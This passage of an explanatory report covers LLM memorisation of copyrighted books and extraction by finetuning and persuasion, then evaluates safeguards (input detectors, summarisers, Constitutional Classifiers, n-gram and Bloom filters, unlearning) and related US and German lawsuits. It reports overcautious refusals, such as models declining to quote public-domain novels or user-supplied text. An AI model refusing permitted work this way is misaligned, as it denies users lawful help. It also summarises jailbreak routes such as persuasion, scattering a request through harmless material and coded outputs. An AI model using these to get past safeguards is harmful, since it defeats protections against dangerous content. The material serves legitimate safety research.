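|---|---|
| Base model | Up to 92.0% |
| After post-training | 10.5% to 24.5% |
| After finetuning on Murakami | 49.7% to 80.3% |

Post-training lowered the scores almost to chance, and finetuning on an unrelated author's work restored most of them. Two French novels followed the same pattern, although all the finetuning examples were in English. The recovered text must have survived post-training, because nothing in the finetuning examples could have supplied it. The scores stayed below their original peak, so post-training may have damaged some of the memorised text, or finetuning may have failed to recover it.

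How the text got into the models is less certain. About 61% of the longest copied runs had no exact match in two large collections of web text, and 80 of the 81 books are in at least one of two well-known pirate libraries. Liu and colleagues call this strong circumstantial evidence that some models learned from complete pirated copies. But many of those runs did match once the researchers ignored capitals and punctuation, and the companies that make the three commercial models have not disclosed all of their training data.

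### From retraining to prompting

Liu and colleagues' experiment used finetuning, which, unlike persuasion, changes a model's weights. The experiment can therefore show that a passage is in the weights, but not that a prompt could extract it from the original model. Ahmed and colleagues have independently shown that prompts alone can recover most of a novel from some deployed models.

The two approaches also overcome different obstacles. Before finetuning, GPT-4o did not refuse Liu and colleagues' requests but wrote its own version of each scene, which was a reasonable response to a request for a passage in the author's style. Its low score of 7.36% therefore shows that a model can comply with a request without reproducing a passage it has stored, and the same behavior may partly explain Llama's scores after post-training. GPT-4o's score doesn't measure how well refusal training protects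 a book when someone asks for its exact words.

A model may neither refuse nor recite a text it has memorised. GPT-4o at first paraphrased *A Game of Thrones*, but after finetuning it produced exact runs of up to 444 words from the novel. Its successor, GPT-4.1, also wrote at length about the novel without reproducing it. GPT-4.1 may have memorised less of the text, since the models differ, but failing to recall a text under one prompt is weak evidence that the text is absent.

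Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, and their results show that finetuning does not always produce longer passages. The longest passage of *A Game of Thrones* that Ahmed and colleagues obtained by prompting was 138 words, while the longest exact run after finetuning was 109. However, Ahmed and colleagues allowed small errors, and an output filter blocked some of the finetuned model's answers. Finetuning also recovered fragments from much more of the book, with a bmc@5 score of 61.2%.

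Persuasion may get a model past a refusal and still produce only a paraphrase. That could be one reason why typical answers in the persuasion experiments on novels had low overlap scores, while a few matched the book closely. The explanations for failed refusals address why a model agrees to answer, but not why it then sometimes recites a passage and sometimes paraphrases it. The finetuning results suggest that a model can have memorised a great deal of text that it doesn't recite when it answers.

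## Safeguards and what they cost

Refusal training leaves memorised text in the model's weights and sometimes fails against persuasive requests, so developers add other safeguards. Some check the request before the model answers, some check the answer, and others change what the model has stored. Each has a drawback, which may be extra computing time, less helpful answers or refusals to provide text that anyone may lawfully have.

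### Detecting persuasion in the input

An input detector labels a user's messages as an attack or as harmless. Giarrusso and colleagues tested GPT-5 in this role. They had 48 students attack a small Italian model in two-hour sessions, which produced 1,364 conversations. From these they selected 91 in which the attack had worked. GPT-5 received only the user's side of each conversation and had to name the jailbreak technique or answer "benign". It did this once unaided and once with a prompt that described the known techniques, including persuasion.

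With the description, GPT-5 detected 71 of the 91 attacks (78.0%), up from 60 (65.9%) without it. It caught 13 attacks that it had missed without the description and missed two that it had caught, a split that would rarely occur by chance. It missed 18 attacks both times. GPT-5 was much worse at identifying how an attack worked. Even with the description, it found on average only 26% of the broad technique families that human annotators had marked.

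All 91 conversations were attacks, so a detector that labeled every conversation a jailbreak would have scored 100%. Giarrusso and colleagues consider false alarms less serious than missed attacks because a false alarm only blocks a harmless prompt, but harmless prompts are far more common than attacks. Suppose that 1,000 of a million conversations are attacks, and that a detector catches 78% of them and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It will block 780 attacks and 9,990 harmless conversations, so 93% of the conversations it blocks will be harmless.

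Detectors designed for gibberish do little against persuasion. In 2024, "How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them", the paper that introduced the taxonomy of 40 persuasion techniques, tested defences against its own prompts. Four of them randomly delete, insert, swap or replace parts of a prompt and check whether the response changes. These edits often stop a string of gibberish from working, but an argument still works with a few typing errors. On GPT-4, persuasion succeeded with 92% of harmful requests without a defence and with 80% to 86% under these four methods.

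### Restating the request before judging it

The same researchers got better results by using a second model to strip the persuasion from each message, leaving only the core request for the chatbot to answer. The table gives the share of 50 harmful requests that succeeded within ten passes through the techniques. The last column is GPT-4's score out of 10 on MT-bench, a test of how well a model handles ordinary requests.

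| Defence | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4's helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 94% | 92% | 8.97 |
| Paraphrase the message | 34% | 58% | 60% | 7.99 |
| System prompt against persuasion | 30% | 12% | 38% | 8.85 |
| Summary by GPT-4 | 22% | 42% | 46% | 6.51 |
| Summary by a model trained for the task | 2% | 4% | 2% | 6.65 |

These models are long out of date. With 50 requests, a rate of 2% is a single success. The test also favoured the trained summariser, because its training used very similar persuasive prompts and nobody adjusted the test prompts to get past it.

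Giving the model a summary of each message instead of the original lowered its helpfulness score from 8.97 to 6.65. A summary discards useful detail along with the persuasion, so a request for a wedding speech that describes the couple at length may become a request for any wedding speech. Context can also change the right answer. A parent whose child has just swallowed some tablets needs a different reply from someone who is curious about the dose. A developer could use the summary only to decide whether to answer, then pass the original message to the model. That should preserve most of the helpfulness, but if the summary made a harmful request look innocent, the model would still receive the persuasive version.

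The system prompt hardly affected helpfulness. It also left GPT-4 open to more than a third of the requests.

### Training on persuasive examples

Comparing the two summarisers gives a rough idea of how much training on persuasive examples can help. When GPT-4 wrote the summaries without special training, 46% of the requests still succeeded on GPT-4. The trained summariser reduced that to 2%, with about the same loss of helpfulness, even though it was based on the weaker GPT-3.5. Its training data paired plain harmful requests with persuasive versions, and included harmless requests so that it would not treat everything as harmful. Both summarisers cut the success rate of a gibberish attack on GPT-3.5 from 86% to 8%, so that benefit came from summarising rather than from the training.

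Developers can instead train the chatbot on persuasive requests paired with the refusals they want. Ackerman and Panickssery's results suggest that this kind of training can work, since it made Llama 3.1 8B much less sensitive to long runs of harmful examples. The training also needs helpful answers to honest but persuasive requests, such as one from a nurse who mentions her job and asks about drug interactions. Otherwise, the model may learn to refuse anyone who gives a reason. Developers then have to test it on kinds of persuasion that the examples left out, because it may have learned to refuse only requests like those in the examples.

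Removing persuasion from pretraining data is not a realistic alternative. The word "persuasion" appears more than 1.5 million times in C4, a widely used collection of web text, and people persuade in most kinds of writing without using the word.

### Refusal training for copyright

A model trained to refuse copyrighted text should still recite books that are out of copyright. Mueller and colleagues tested this on seven models with 20 protected books and 20 in the public domain. They counted the characters that each model reproduced in passages of more than 160 characters, averaged them per book, and divided:

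copyright discrimination ratio = characters per protected book ÷ characters per public-domain book

A low ratio suggests that a model withholds protected text specifically. The ratio fell sharply for two OpenAI models during 2023.

| Model version | Protected | Public domain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 2,895 | 25,390 | 0.114 |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 62 | 2,716 | 0.023 |
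| GPT-4, June 2023 | 3,324 | 23,199 | 0.143 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 775 | 33,034 | 0.023 |

The November versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have the same ratio, but GPT-3.5 reproduced 89% less public-domain text than in June, while GPT-4 reproduced 42% more. In a hand-labelled sample, GPT-3.5 refused 96% of requests for protected books and 91% of requests for public-domain books. GPT-4 refused 74% and 19%, respectively. It still gave a passage of more than 160 characters in 7% of its answers about protected books.

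A low ratio doesn't prove that a developer trained a model to avoid reproducing copyrighted text. Alpaca, a small model whose outputs never mentioned copyright, scored 0.022 because it could reproduce almost no text. A model that has memorized old classics better than recent bestsellers would also score low.

Some of GPT-4's mistakes were inconsistencies. It sometimes gave the correct publication date of an old book and then described the book as under copyright. In about 3% of a smaller sample, it output a refusal but still reproduced a long passage.

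Liu and colleagues found even larger differences between models in their *SHIELD* tests. They asked for a book's opening directly in half of their prompts and supplied its first 50 words in the other half.

| Model | Refusals, copyrighted books | Refusals, public-domain books |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 75% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 4% |
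| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 17% |

Claude 3 Haiku refused requests for copyrighted and public-domain books equally often, so its high refusal rate is no evidence that it could recognise a protected book. It declined to quote *A Tale of Two Cities*, published in 1859, on copyright grounds. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused only requests for public-domain books. GPT-4o distinguished the two groups best, but it refused 75% of requests for books that are out of copyright in some countries and protected in others. The right response to those requests depends on where the user is, which a model may not know.

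Models also sometimes refuse to work with copyrighted text that the user has supplied. When Xu and colleagues included a copyrighted passage in the prompt, GPT-4 Turbo refused 53% of requests to repeat it, 19% to translate it, 5% to extract part of it and none to paraphrase it. The other five models refused at most 22% of any type of request. A copyright notice on the passage, whether original or generic, made GPT-4 Turbo copy somewhat less but barely changed how the other five behaved. Calling the text "copyrighted" in the request and adding a warning ten times lowered GPT-4 Turbo's overlap score to below 40%, but did not stop the copying.

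Xu and colleagues treat a low refusal rate as a failure to respect copyright. That is reasonable for a service that fetches and republishes other people's articles. But a student who pastes in an article and asks for its third sentence already has the text, so a refusal inconveniences her and does little for the publisher. The copyright notice is the same in both cases, so the model can't use it to distinguish them.

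### Checking the question and the answer together

The best-documented safeguards against models giving dangerous instructions are classifiers that run alongside the model. *Constitutional Classifiers*, a 2025 Anthropic paper, introduced a system with one classifier for the user's message and another for the answer. Developers train both on artificial examples based on a list of rules about what is permitted. The paper reports that the system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

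*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around this system. Attackers scattered a harmful question through harmless material, or got the model to answer in coded language that looked harmless by itself. These methods also made the model less capable, with Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test falling from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another. The gap between the two suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce the quality of the answers less.

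The researchers therefore built an *exchange classifier*, which checks the answer in the context of the question as the model writes. They paid people to try to make each system answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

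| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |

If the exchange classifier had the same rate of vulnerabilities as the separate classifiers, the attackers would have found about four. They found two, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The two-stage system had the same low rate in a larger test, which makes a real improvement more likely. However, the systems did not all protect the same model, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards for the two-stage test.

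The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the separate ones. In the two-stage system, a classifier that needs little compute screens all traffic and sends about 10% of it to a more accurate one. A false alarm at the first stage uses some computing time but doesn't cause a refusal. This arrangement, with other improvements, cut compute use by a factor of 5.4.

The final version replaces the low-compute classifier with a *linear probe*, a simple formula applied to activations that the model has already computed. It uses less than a fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier. In a trial, it flagged 0.05% of real traffic, some of which may have been real attacks. After more than 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody had found one method that drew fully detailed answers to all eight questions. Expert attackers working outside the reward programme had managed this against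 the earlier two-stage system, with considerable effort and automated tools.

Cunningham and colleagues did not test persuasion separately. Persuasion could in principle affect an exchange classifier more than a classifier that receives only the answer, because the exchange classifier's input includes the user's story. Their results also don't carry over to copyright, because a classifier can learn to recognize dangerous chemistry, but whether a paragraph is protected depends on who wrote those exact words and when.

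### Matching the answer against protected works

A developer who has the protected works can compare the model's output with them directly. An exact-match filter starts with a list of every run of *n* words in those works. MemFree, a method from 2023, applies the list while the model writes. It rejects any word that would complete a listed run, and the model uses its next choice instead. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) tests MemFree with runs of 3 to 10 tokens.

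If the filter blocks every run of four words in the invented sentence "The baker counted nine blue plates before the bell rang", its list has seven entries, from "the baker counted nine" to "before the bell rang". A model that has memorised the sentence writes "The baker counted", but the filter rejects "nine", so the model writes "ten". After "blue plates before", the filter rejects "the", and the model writes "a". The result, "The baker counted ten blue plates before a bell rang", keeps eight of the ten original words in their original order.

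| Answer | Listed run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The baker counted nine blue plates before the bell rang | All seven | Blocked |
| The baker counted ten blue plates before a bell rang | None | Passes |
| Before the bell sounded, the baker had counted nine plates, all blue | None | Passes |
| Le boulanger compta neuf assiettes bleues avant que la cloche sonne | None | Passes |
| The children sat down before the bell rang | "before the bell rang" | Blocked |

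The last answer matches only by coincidence. Longer runs would prevent most such accidents but let longer copied fragments through.

Because the filter checks only the answer, persuasion can get past it only by changing the answer, for instance by getting the model to translate the passage. Mueller and colleagues found that requests for text in a disguised spelling drew more copyrighted text from GPT-4 than direct requests did.

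Small differences from the original text also arise by accident. Mueller and colleagues found 31,747 copied passages of more than 160 characters when they allowed isolated words to differ, but only 20,811 when they required an exact match. Exact matching at that length missed about a third of the passages, mostly because of British and American spellings, different editions or a dropped word. A filter that checks for short runs of matching words would still catch parts of most of these passages.

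Liu and colleagues measured the effect of MemFree on Llama 3 8B. For copyrighted books, the average longest match fell from 7.8 words to 3.4, and the highest from 98 to 16. ROUGE-L, which also counts matches with gaps, fell only from 0.150 to 0.133. The model refused no more often than before. Asked for the opening of a famous novel, it mixed the book's sentences with invented details and presented the whole passage as the original. Users may believe such a false quotation, a risk that a clear refusal avoids.

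The study's own system, SHIELD, is designed to make the chatbot refuse instead. It compares text with a statistical model of each protected work and looks up the copyright status of any match on the web. If the work is protected, SHIELD gives the chatbot worked examples of refusing to quote while still offering a summary. Refusals for copyrighted books rose from 49% to 100% on GPT-4o, from 5% to 85% on Llama 3 and from 0% to 95% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. These figures come from prompts that used direct requests or opening passages, not from the study's 76 jailbreak templates. SHIELD's last step depends on the chatbot following the examples, so persuasion might stop it from working.

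*Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* describes another approach, a system that alternates between detecting long quotations and rewriting the passages that contain them. Its guarantee covers only long verbatim quotations, so a close paraphrase still meets it.

To search a very large list quickly, this system uses a *Bloom filter*, a long row of bits that all start at zero. Several formulas convert each listed run into positions in the row, and the program sets the bits at those positions to one. To check a new run, the program calculates its positions. If any bit there is zero, the run is certainly not on the list. If all are one, it probably is. With *b* bits per listed run and *h* formulas, the chance of a false alarm is about

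(1 − e^(−h/b))^h

A Bloom filter with ten bits per stored run of words and seven hash functions has a false positive rate of 0.8%, which would mean about eight false alarms in a 1,000-word answer. With 30 bits per run and 21 hash functions, the rate falls below one in a million. The filter always detects an exact copy of a run on its list, but it can't recognise one that differs by a single word.

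Exact matching also can't distinguish between reasons for quoting. Mueller and colleagues explain that European law permits quotation when a new text uses it to illustrate a point or support a comparison. A filter that blocks short runs of matching text will stop a critic's quotation along with a pirated page. If the filter blocks only long runs, the critic can quote, but anyone can also collect a book in short pieces.

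### OpenAI's account of its own measures

OpenAI's brief against the authors also describes its safeguards. This is one party's account in a dispute. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company uses four kinds of measure against regurgitation:

- It has removed duplicate training text since at least 2019, when it was working on GPT-2. For GPT-3 it added a search for near-duplicates, and for later models a search for repeated phrases, such as passages that many book reviews quote.
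- It avoids training on the same excerpt again until the model has gone through the whole training set. It also uses standard techniques that discourage a model from learning the peculiarities of single examples.
- It trains models to recognise and refuse requests for copyrighted text.
- It checks outputs against a Bloom filter as the model writes them. The filter covers a subset of the training data, which OpenAI chose by testing which sequences its models were most likely to regurgitate.

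OpenAI calls its refusal training "enormously successful" based on internal evaluations, but its brief gives no success rate and no figure for wrongful refusals. As evidence that the measures work together, OpenAI cites the searches of ChatGPT conversations, which found very little copying from books. Those searches can't show how much each measure contributed, or how much of the low rate is due to users rarely asking for a book's text. The filter's list includes only passages that the internal tests identified, so the filter would miss any others.

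Tests by Mueller and colleagues provide some independent evidence of a filter. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 sometimes began to recite a protected book and stopped abruptly after a few words. These interruptions were common in the June 2023 versions but happened only seven times in the tests of the November versions. Better refusal training would explain the change, since a model that declines at the start produces no protected text for a filter to stop.

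### Changing what the model has stored

Removing duplicates from training data works because models memorise repeated passages more readily. It does nothing for a model that is already trained, and it is hard to do thoroughly because a well-known paragraph may remain in hundreds of reviews and essays, each quoting a different part of it.

Developers can also filter a work out of the training data altogether by deleting any text that shares a run of *n* words with it. Setting *n* to 50 leaves in a review that quotes 30 words of the work, while setting it to 5 also deletes unrelated text that shares a common phrase. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports that a model can sometimes complete a text word for word even after researchers have removed it from the training data, possibly because near-copies remain.

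*Unlearning* removes particular material from a trained model. *Obliviate* (2025) proposes a limited form that adjusts the weights so the model stops reproducing chosen passages but otherwise keeps its abilities. Developers could use it to patch a model when an author reports a problem, and it requires no extra computation when the model runs. Its stated aim is to prevent copying during normal use, a weaker goal than withstanding a determined user.

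Unlearning can also remove too much. Liu and colleagues warn that a model may no longer recognise a character as famous as Harry Potter, even though discussing him is legal. Milder interventions have a similar trade-off. *SCOPE* (2025) describes a method that suppresses part of a model's internal representation as the model generates text. On a version of Gemma 2, extending the method from 1,000 internal dimensions to 2,000 improved its score for reducing copying from 68.5% to 72.5%, but accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 63.1% to 57.9%.

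It is difficult to tell whether unlearning has worked. One of two tests in *Copyright Detective*, from Zhang and colleagues, measures the probabilities a model gives to the least predictable words in a passage. These should be low if the model no longer remembers the text, so if they are high, some memory probably remains. The test requires access to these probabilities, which companies often don't reveal. If the user also has comparable passages that the model has never seen, the system can measure how much more predictable the copyrighted text is.

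The other test compares a model's internal activity before and after unlearning. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated it with ten questions about invented facts and attributed the large differences they found in the last three layers to unlearning. But they describe comparing the original Llama 2 with a version finetuned on those facts. Neither model had unlearned anything, so the result shows only that learning the facts changed the model's activity. They acknowledge that such changes don't prove erasure and can have other causes, including ordinary safety training.

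A better demonstration of unlearning would test one model before it learned a text, after it learned the text, and after it unlearned it. Researchers would try to extract the text from the unlearned model with persuasive and repeated prompts, then finetune the model on unrelated books and try again, since such finetuning has made other models recite novels they had stopped reciting. They would also need to ask the unlearned model ordinary questions about the text to check whether it had lost more than the wording.

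## What elicited text proves in court

A researcher can extract a protected passage from a model without anyone having broken the law. In court, the passage may bear on three separate questions: whether the model itself holds a copy of the work, whether the output is an infringing copy, and who is responsible when a user worked to obtain it. A passage that took thousands of attempts to elicit may be good evidence that the model stores the text but poor evidence that the developer should be held responsible for the output.

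### Copies, outputs and fair use

US law defines a copy as a physical object from which someone can reproduce the work, directly or with a machine. Extraction is directly relevant because weights on a disk might meet that definition if someone can get the work out of them.

Courts judge an output by comparing its wording with the original. In its September 2026 brief, OpenAI argued that any claim about a particular output would need its own infringement analysis. It also cited an earlier ruling in the same litigation that two texts are not unlawfully similar if they share only facts and ideas. An accurate summary of a news article may therefore be lawful even if the model has memorised the article.

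Some unauthorised copying is lawful in the United States as *fair use*. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. A use that gives the material a new purpose, which lawyers call transformative, is more likely to qualify. The defendant has to prove fair use. Courts can reach different results for downloading a book, training on it and reproducing it. Elicited text matters most when courts weigh the amount taken and the market effect, because it shows how much of the work a service could make available to the public.

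### The prompts behind Exhibit J

When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it attached Exhibit J, which contained 100 examples of GPT-4 producing paragraphs from the newspaper's articles. OpenAI (2024) responded that the *Times* had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". It alleged that the examples took tens of thousands of attempts, exploited a bug and relied on deceptive prompts that broke its terms of use. It also complained that the prompts contained parts of the articles, and that the *Times* had not disclosed its settings or any system prompt.

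OpenAI objected separately to two ChatGPT conversations quoted in the complaint. It said the chatbot had given scattered quotations out of order and the *Times* had rearranged them to look continuous. In one conversation, the quotations came to 105 words from an article of more than 16,000.

The New York Times called the hacking charge "as irrelevant as it is false". In the *Plaintiff's Memorandum of Law in Opposition* (2024), its lawyers said the newspaper had entered the first few words or sentences of its own articles. They argued that it had to test the model this way because OpenAI did not disclose its training data. The two accounts are partly compatible, because someone can supply only an opening and still need thousands of attempts, as Ahmed and colleagues did with GPT-4.1.

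The argument resumed in March 2026, when OpenAI asked the court to make the publishers hand over the prompts and outputs used to create Exhibit J. It also wanted to question the newspaper's consultant under oath, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). Apparently no one has reported the outcome of that request.

A full record would include how often the attempts failed and how much of each article the prompts supplied. If the 100 examples took 50,000 attempts, the success rate would be 0.2%, which would weaken any claim about what ordinary readers receive. But the model would still have produced all 100 examples, and any long run of words missing from the prompts would still need an explanation.

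The exhibit is also less important than it was in 2023, when the *Times* could not see what OpenAI had trained on. The publishers now compare their articles with the defendants' own copies. According to PPC Land, the *Times* and the *Daily News* group seek judgment only for articles where at least 80% of the three-word sequences appear in the defendants' copy and the two texts share 16 consecutive words. Such a match can prove copying for training without any chatbot output.

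### Responsibility for what users obtain

The *Times* also used its examples to support a claim of *contributory infringement*, which holds one party liable for another's copying. It alleged that users infringed its copyrights and that OpenAI knowingly helped them. OpenAI replied that the examples could not show infringement by users, because the *Times* had produced them itself and a copyright owner may authorise copies of its own work. The *Times* answered that its claim covered all users. It cited press reports from 2023 that people were using ChatGPT's browsing feature to get past paywalls, and that OpenAI had suspended the feature.

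In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein let the claim proceed. He found that the examples and the publicity together supported a "plausible inference" that users had infringed, as quoted in IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025). At that stage, a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true, so the ruling did not settle whether the prompts were fair.

The Supreme Court then changed the test in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, decided on March 25, 2026, which concerned an internet provider whose customers had infringed copyrights. The Court held that knowing some customers infringe is no longer enough for contributory infringement. A plaintiff must show intent, and can do so only by proving that the provider induced the infringement or tailored its service to it (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright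 Liability for Internet Service Providers*, 2026).

The *Times* dropped its contributory claim against OpenAI in June. Music publishers had already abandoned similar claims against Anthropic, according to *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026), a post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows these cases. In August, Judge Stein dismissed with prejudice the news publishers' claims that OpenAI and Microsoft had materially contributed to infringement by users, so the publishers can't bring those claims again. He also refused to let the *Times* and the *Daily News* group add new theories against Microsoft, according to the blog's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026). Ziff Davis can still revive its claims about nine newer models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.

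Under this test, the developer's case is probably stronger if the user had to overcome repeated refusals to get the text. Refusal training and terms of use that ban extraction are evidence that the company did not intend the copying. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* similarly concludes that a developer whose tool has substantial lawful uses is not liable merely because some users infringe, provided that it does not steer them towards infringement. The publishers point to custom chatbots that third parties built on OpenAI's platform, with names such as "Bypass Paywall". These suggest that some people want the articles for free, but they are weaker evidence of OpenAI's intent.

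A plaintiff can still claim *direct* infringement, arguing that the company itself made the copy when its system produced the output. American courts often ask whose act caused the copying. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), which involved a cable company that ran video recorders remotely for its customers, the federal appeals court that covers New York held that the customer who ordered a recording made the copy. A developer could compare that customer to a user who talks a chatbot into reciting an article. The publishers could reply that OpenAI chose the training data and that its model supplied words the user did not have.

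The court may have to resolve that dispute later, because the publishers' own motion for judgment covers their claims about outputs only against Microsoft. They argue that before ruling on those claims against OpenAI, the court must decide whether to penalise the company for its handling of the chat logs.

### What *Bartz* and *Kadrey* assumed

OpenAI relies heavily on two California decisions from June 2025 that found training on books to be fair use. The authors who sued did not show in either case that a model had given users substantial passages from their books.

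In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the authors did not allege that Claude had given users infringing copies. Judge William Alsup noted that Anthropic had placed filtering software between the model and its users, and wrote that infringing outputs would have made it a different case. He accepted for the sake of argument that the model had memorised the books, but still called the technology "among the most transformative many of us will see in our lifetimes".

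Alsup considered the acquisition of pirated books separately and was much less forgiving. The Authors Guild's *Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law* (2026), filed in the New York litigation, quotes his view that such piracy is "inherently, irredeemably infringing". Anthropic later agreed to settle the case for $1.5 billion. An AI company can therefore end up paying a very large sum even when nobody has shown that its chatbot reproduced any text.

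In *Kadrey v. Meta*, experts tried prompts designed to force Meta's Llama models to recite the plaintiffs' books, and obtained no more than about 50 words from any book. Judge Vince Chhabria considered that too little to matter. He ruled for Meta based on the evidence the plaintiffs had presented, but warned that companies that train on copyrighted works often create something that will "dramatically undermine the market" for those works. In July 2026, he refused to let the plaintiffs seek an early appeal on the downloading of pirated books, according to Copyhype (2026).

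Later extraction studies weaken the factual premise behind both decisions. Within a few months of Alsup's order, Ahmed and colleagues recovered almost all of the first *Harry Potter* novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and other researchers reproduced it from Llama 3.1 70B. A court can no longer assume that a commercial model's safeguards prevent it from reproducing long passages, or that Llama can produce only a few dozen words of any book.

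The studies do not show that either judge was wrong about the books in front of him. Models memorise J. K. Rowling's first novel exceptionally well, but she was not a plaintiff in either case. In their 2025 study of open-weight models, Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost none of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta. An author would have a stronger case than Kadrey did if the model could reproduce long passages of their book.

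Elicited text would also affect the two decisions differently. Alsup had already assumed that the model stored the books, so further proof of storage, including Liu and colleagues' finetuning results, would not change his reasoning, but proof that users could obtain the text from Claude would undermine it. Chhabria's conclusion about the small amount of text would fail for a heavily memorised book, but his main concern was that new works written by AI could crowd out human ones, which could happen even if they copied no sentences.

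### The motions of September 2026

OpenAI, Microsoft and the news publishers asked Judge Stein for summary judgment on September 4, 2026. The authors filed a similar motion. A judge can grant summary judgment when the facts that matter are not in real dispute.

OpenAI's case on outputs relies on its experts' finding that regurgitation is very rare in real conversations, and on a comparison with *Authors Guild v. Google* (*Google Books*). In that 2015 decision, the appeals court for New York held that Google could scan millions of books for a search tool that displayed short snippets. The plaintiffs' researchers had pieced together 16% of a book from the snippets. OpenAI points out that the news publishers' experts extracted, on average, less than 4.4% of each article, counting only articles from which they extracted any text.

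The comparison depends on continuity as well as the percentages. In *Google Books*, the court stressed that even a large effort produced only "discontinuous, tiny fragments", which could not replace the book. A language model can produce a continuous passage, such as the 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones* that the authors' expert obtained.

The *Times* argues that *Bartz* and *Kadrey* do not apply because the plaintiffs in those cases did not show that AI outputs competed with their work, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up*. The newspaper also wants the court to follow the Supreme Court and its own appeals court rather than two trial judges in California.

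Much of the publishers' evidence of competition does not involve verbatim copying. They calculate that OpenAI's models could generate a million 500-word news-style articles for about $6,800. They argue that such material dilutes the market for journalism, a theory they take from Chhabria's opinion. If the court accepts it, the publishers could show market harm without Exhibit J. Otherwise, evidence that ChatGPT can replace an article with its own text becomes more important.

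The Justice Department filed a statement supporting OpenAI's fair use defence the day before the motions. According to OpenAI's page *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the company complained in September that the plaintiffs' lawyers had funded a key study without disclosing it. OpenAI says the court granted its motion in October and the plaintiffs withdrew the study.

Judge Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups on November 6 but had not decided the motions five days later, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). He does not appear to have ruled by early December.

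### Song lyrics in Munich

A German court has answered all three questions against OpenAI. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued over nine well-known German songs whose lyrics ChatGPT reproduced largely verbatim in response to simple requests. On November 11, 2025, the Regional Court of Munich I upheld most of GEMA's claims, including those for damages and an injunction, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The court rejected a claim that OpenAI had violated personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to the wrong people.

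PwC's *LG München* explains that the court compared the model's outputs with the lyrics in the training data and concluded that texts of such length and complexity could not match by chance. The court inferred that the model's parameters held the lyrics in a reproducible form, and it treated this as a copy in the legal sense. GEMA did not have to identify which parameters stored which line.

European law lets companies copy works to analyse them, under an exception for text and data mining. The court accepted that the exception could cover preparing training data, but did not extend it to lyrics that remain in the finished model.

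The court held OpenAI liable rather than the users who had typed the requests, because OpenAI had selected the training data and ran the models, and the prompts were simple. *The Show is Over (for the Time Being)* (Hitz, 2026) also summarises the rule as covering full lyrics that appear in response to simple prompts. If GEMA had needed thousands of garbled requests, the finding that the model contained a copy could still have stood, because it depends on the output matching the lyrics. But OpenAI would have had a better argument that the user was responsible for the output.

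The judgment is not final. An appeal was pending in April 2026, according to the law professor Achim Förster (2026), and no decision seems to have been reported since. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the Munich court referred to a Hungarian case, C-250/25, in which the EU's Court of Justice was due to interpret the relevant rules. *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, a post on the legal blog TechnoLlama, describes some of the Munich court's reasoning as helpful and some as unconvincing.

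The same court went further on July 31, 2026, in GEMA's case against Suno, which generates music with AI. Suno did not dispute that it had trained on the six songs at issue, and relatively simple prompts reproduced them, according to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*. The judges compared the model to a JPEG image or an MP3 file, which discards some detail but still holds the work. They also examined US fair use at length and found that the training in the United States had infringed copyright.

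The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) says the result directly contradicts a British court's ruling, in Getty Images' case against Stability AI, that an image model was not itself an infringing copy. The two Munich decisions come from the same court, so they are not independent support for the opposite view.

### What the European code asks of developers

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) addresses infringing outputs before any lawsuit. Developers who sign its copyright chapter agree to use "appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards to stop their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. They also agree to prohibit infringing uses in their terms or, for models released under an open-source licence, to warn users against those uses in the documentation. Both commitments apply whether the developer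 runs the model in its own product or supplies it to another company.

The code is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

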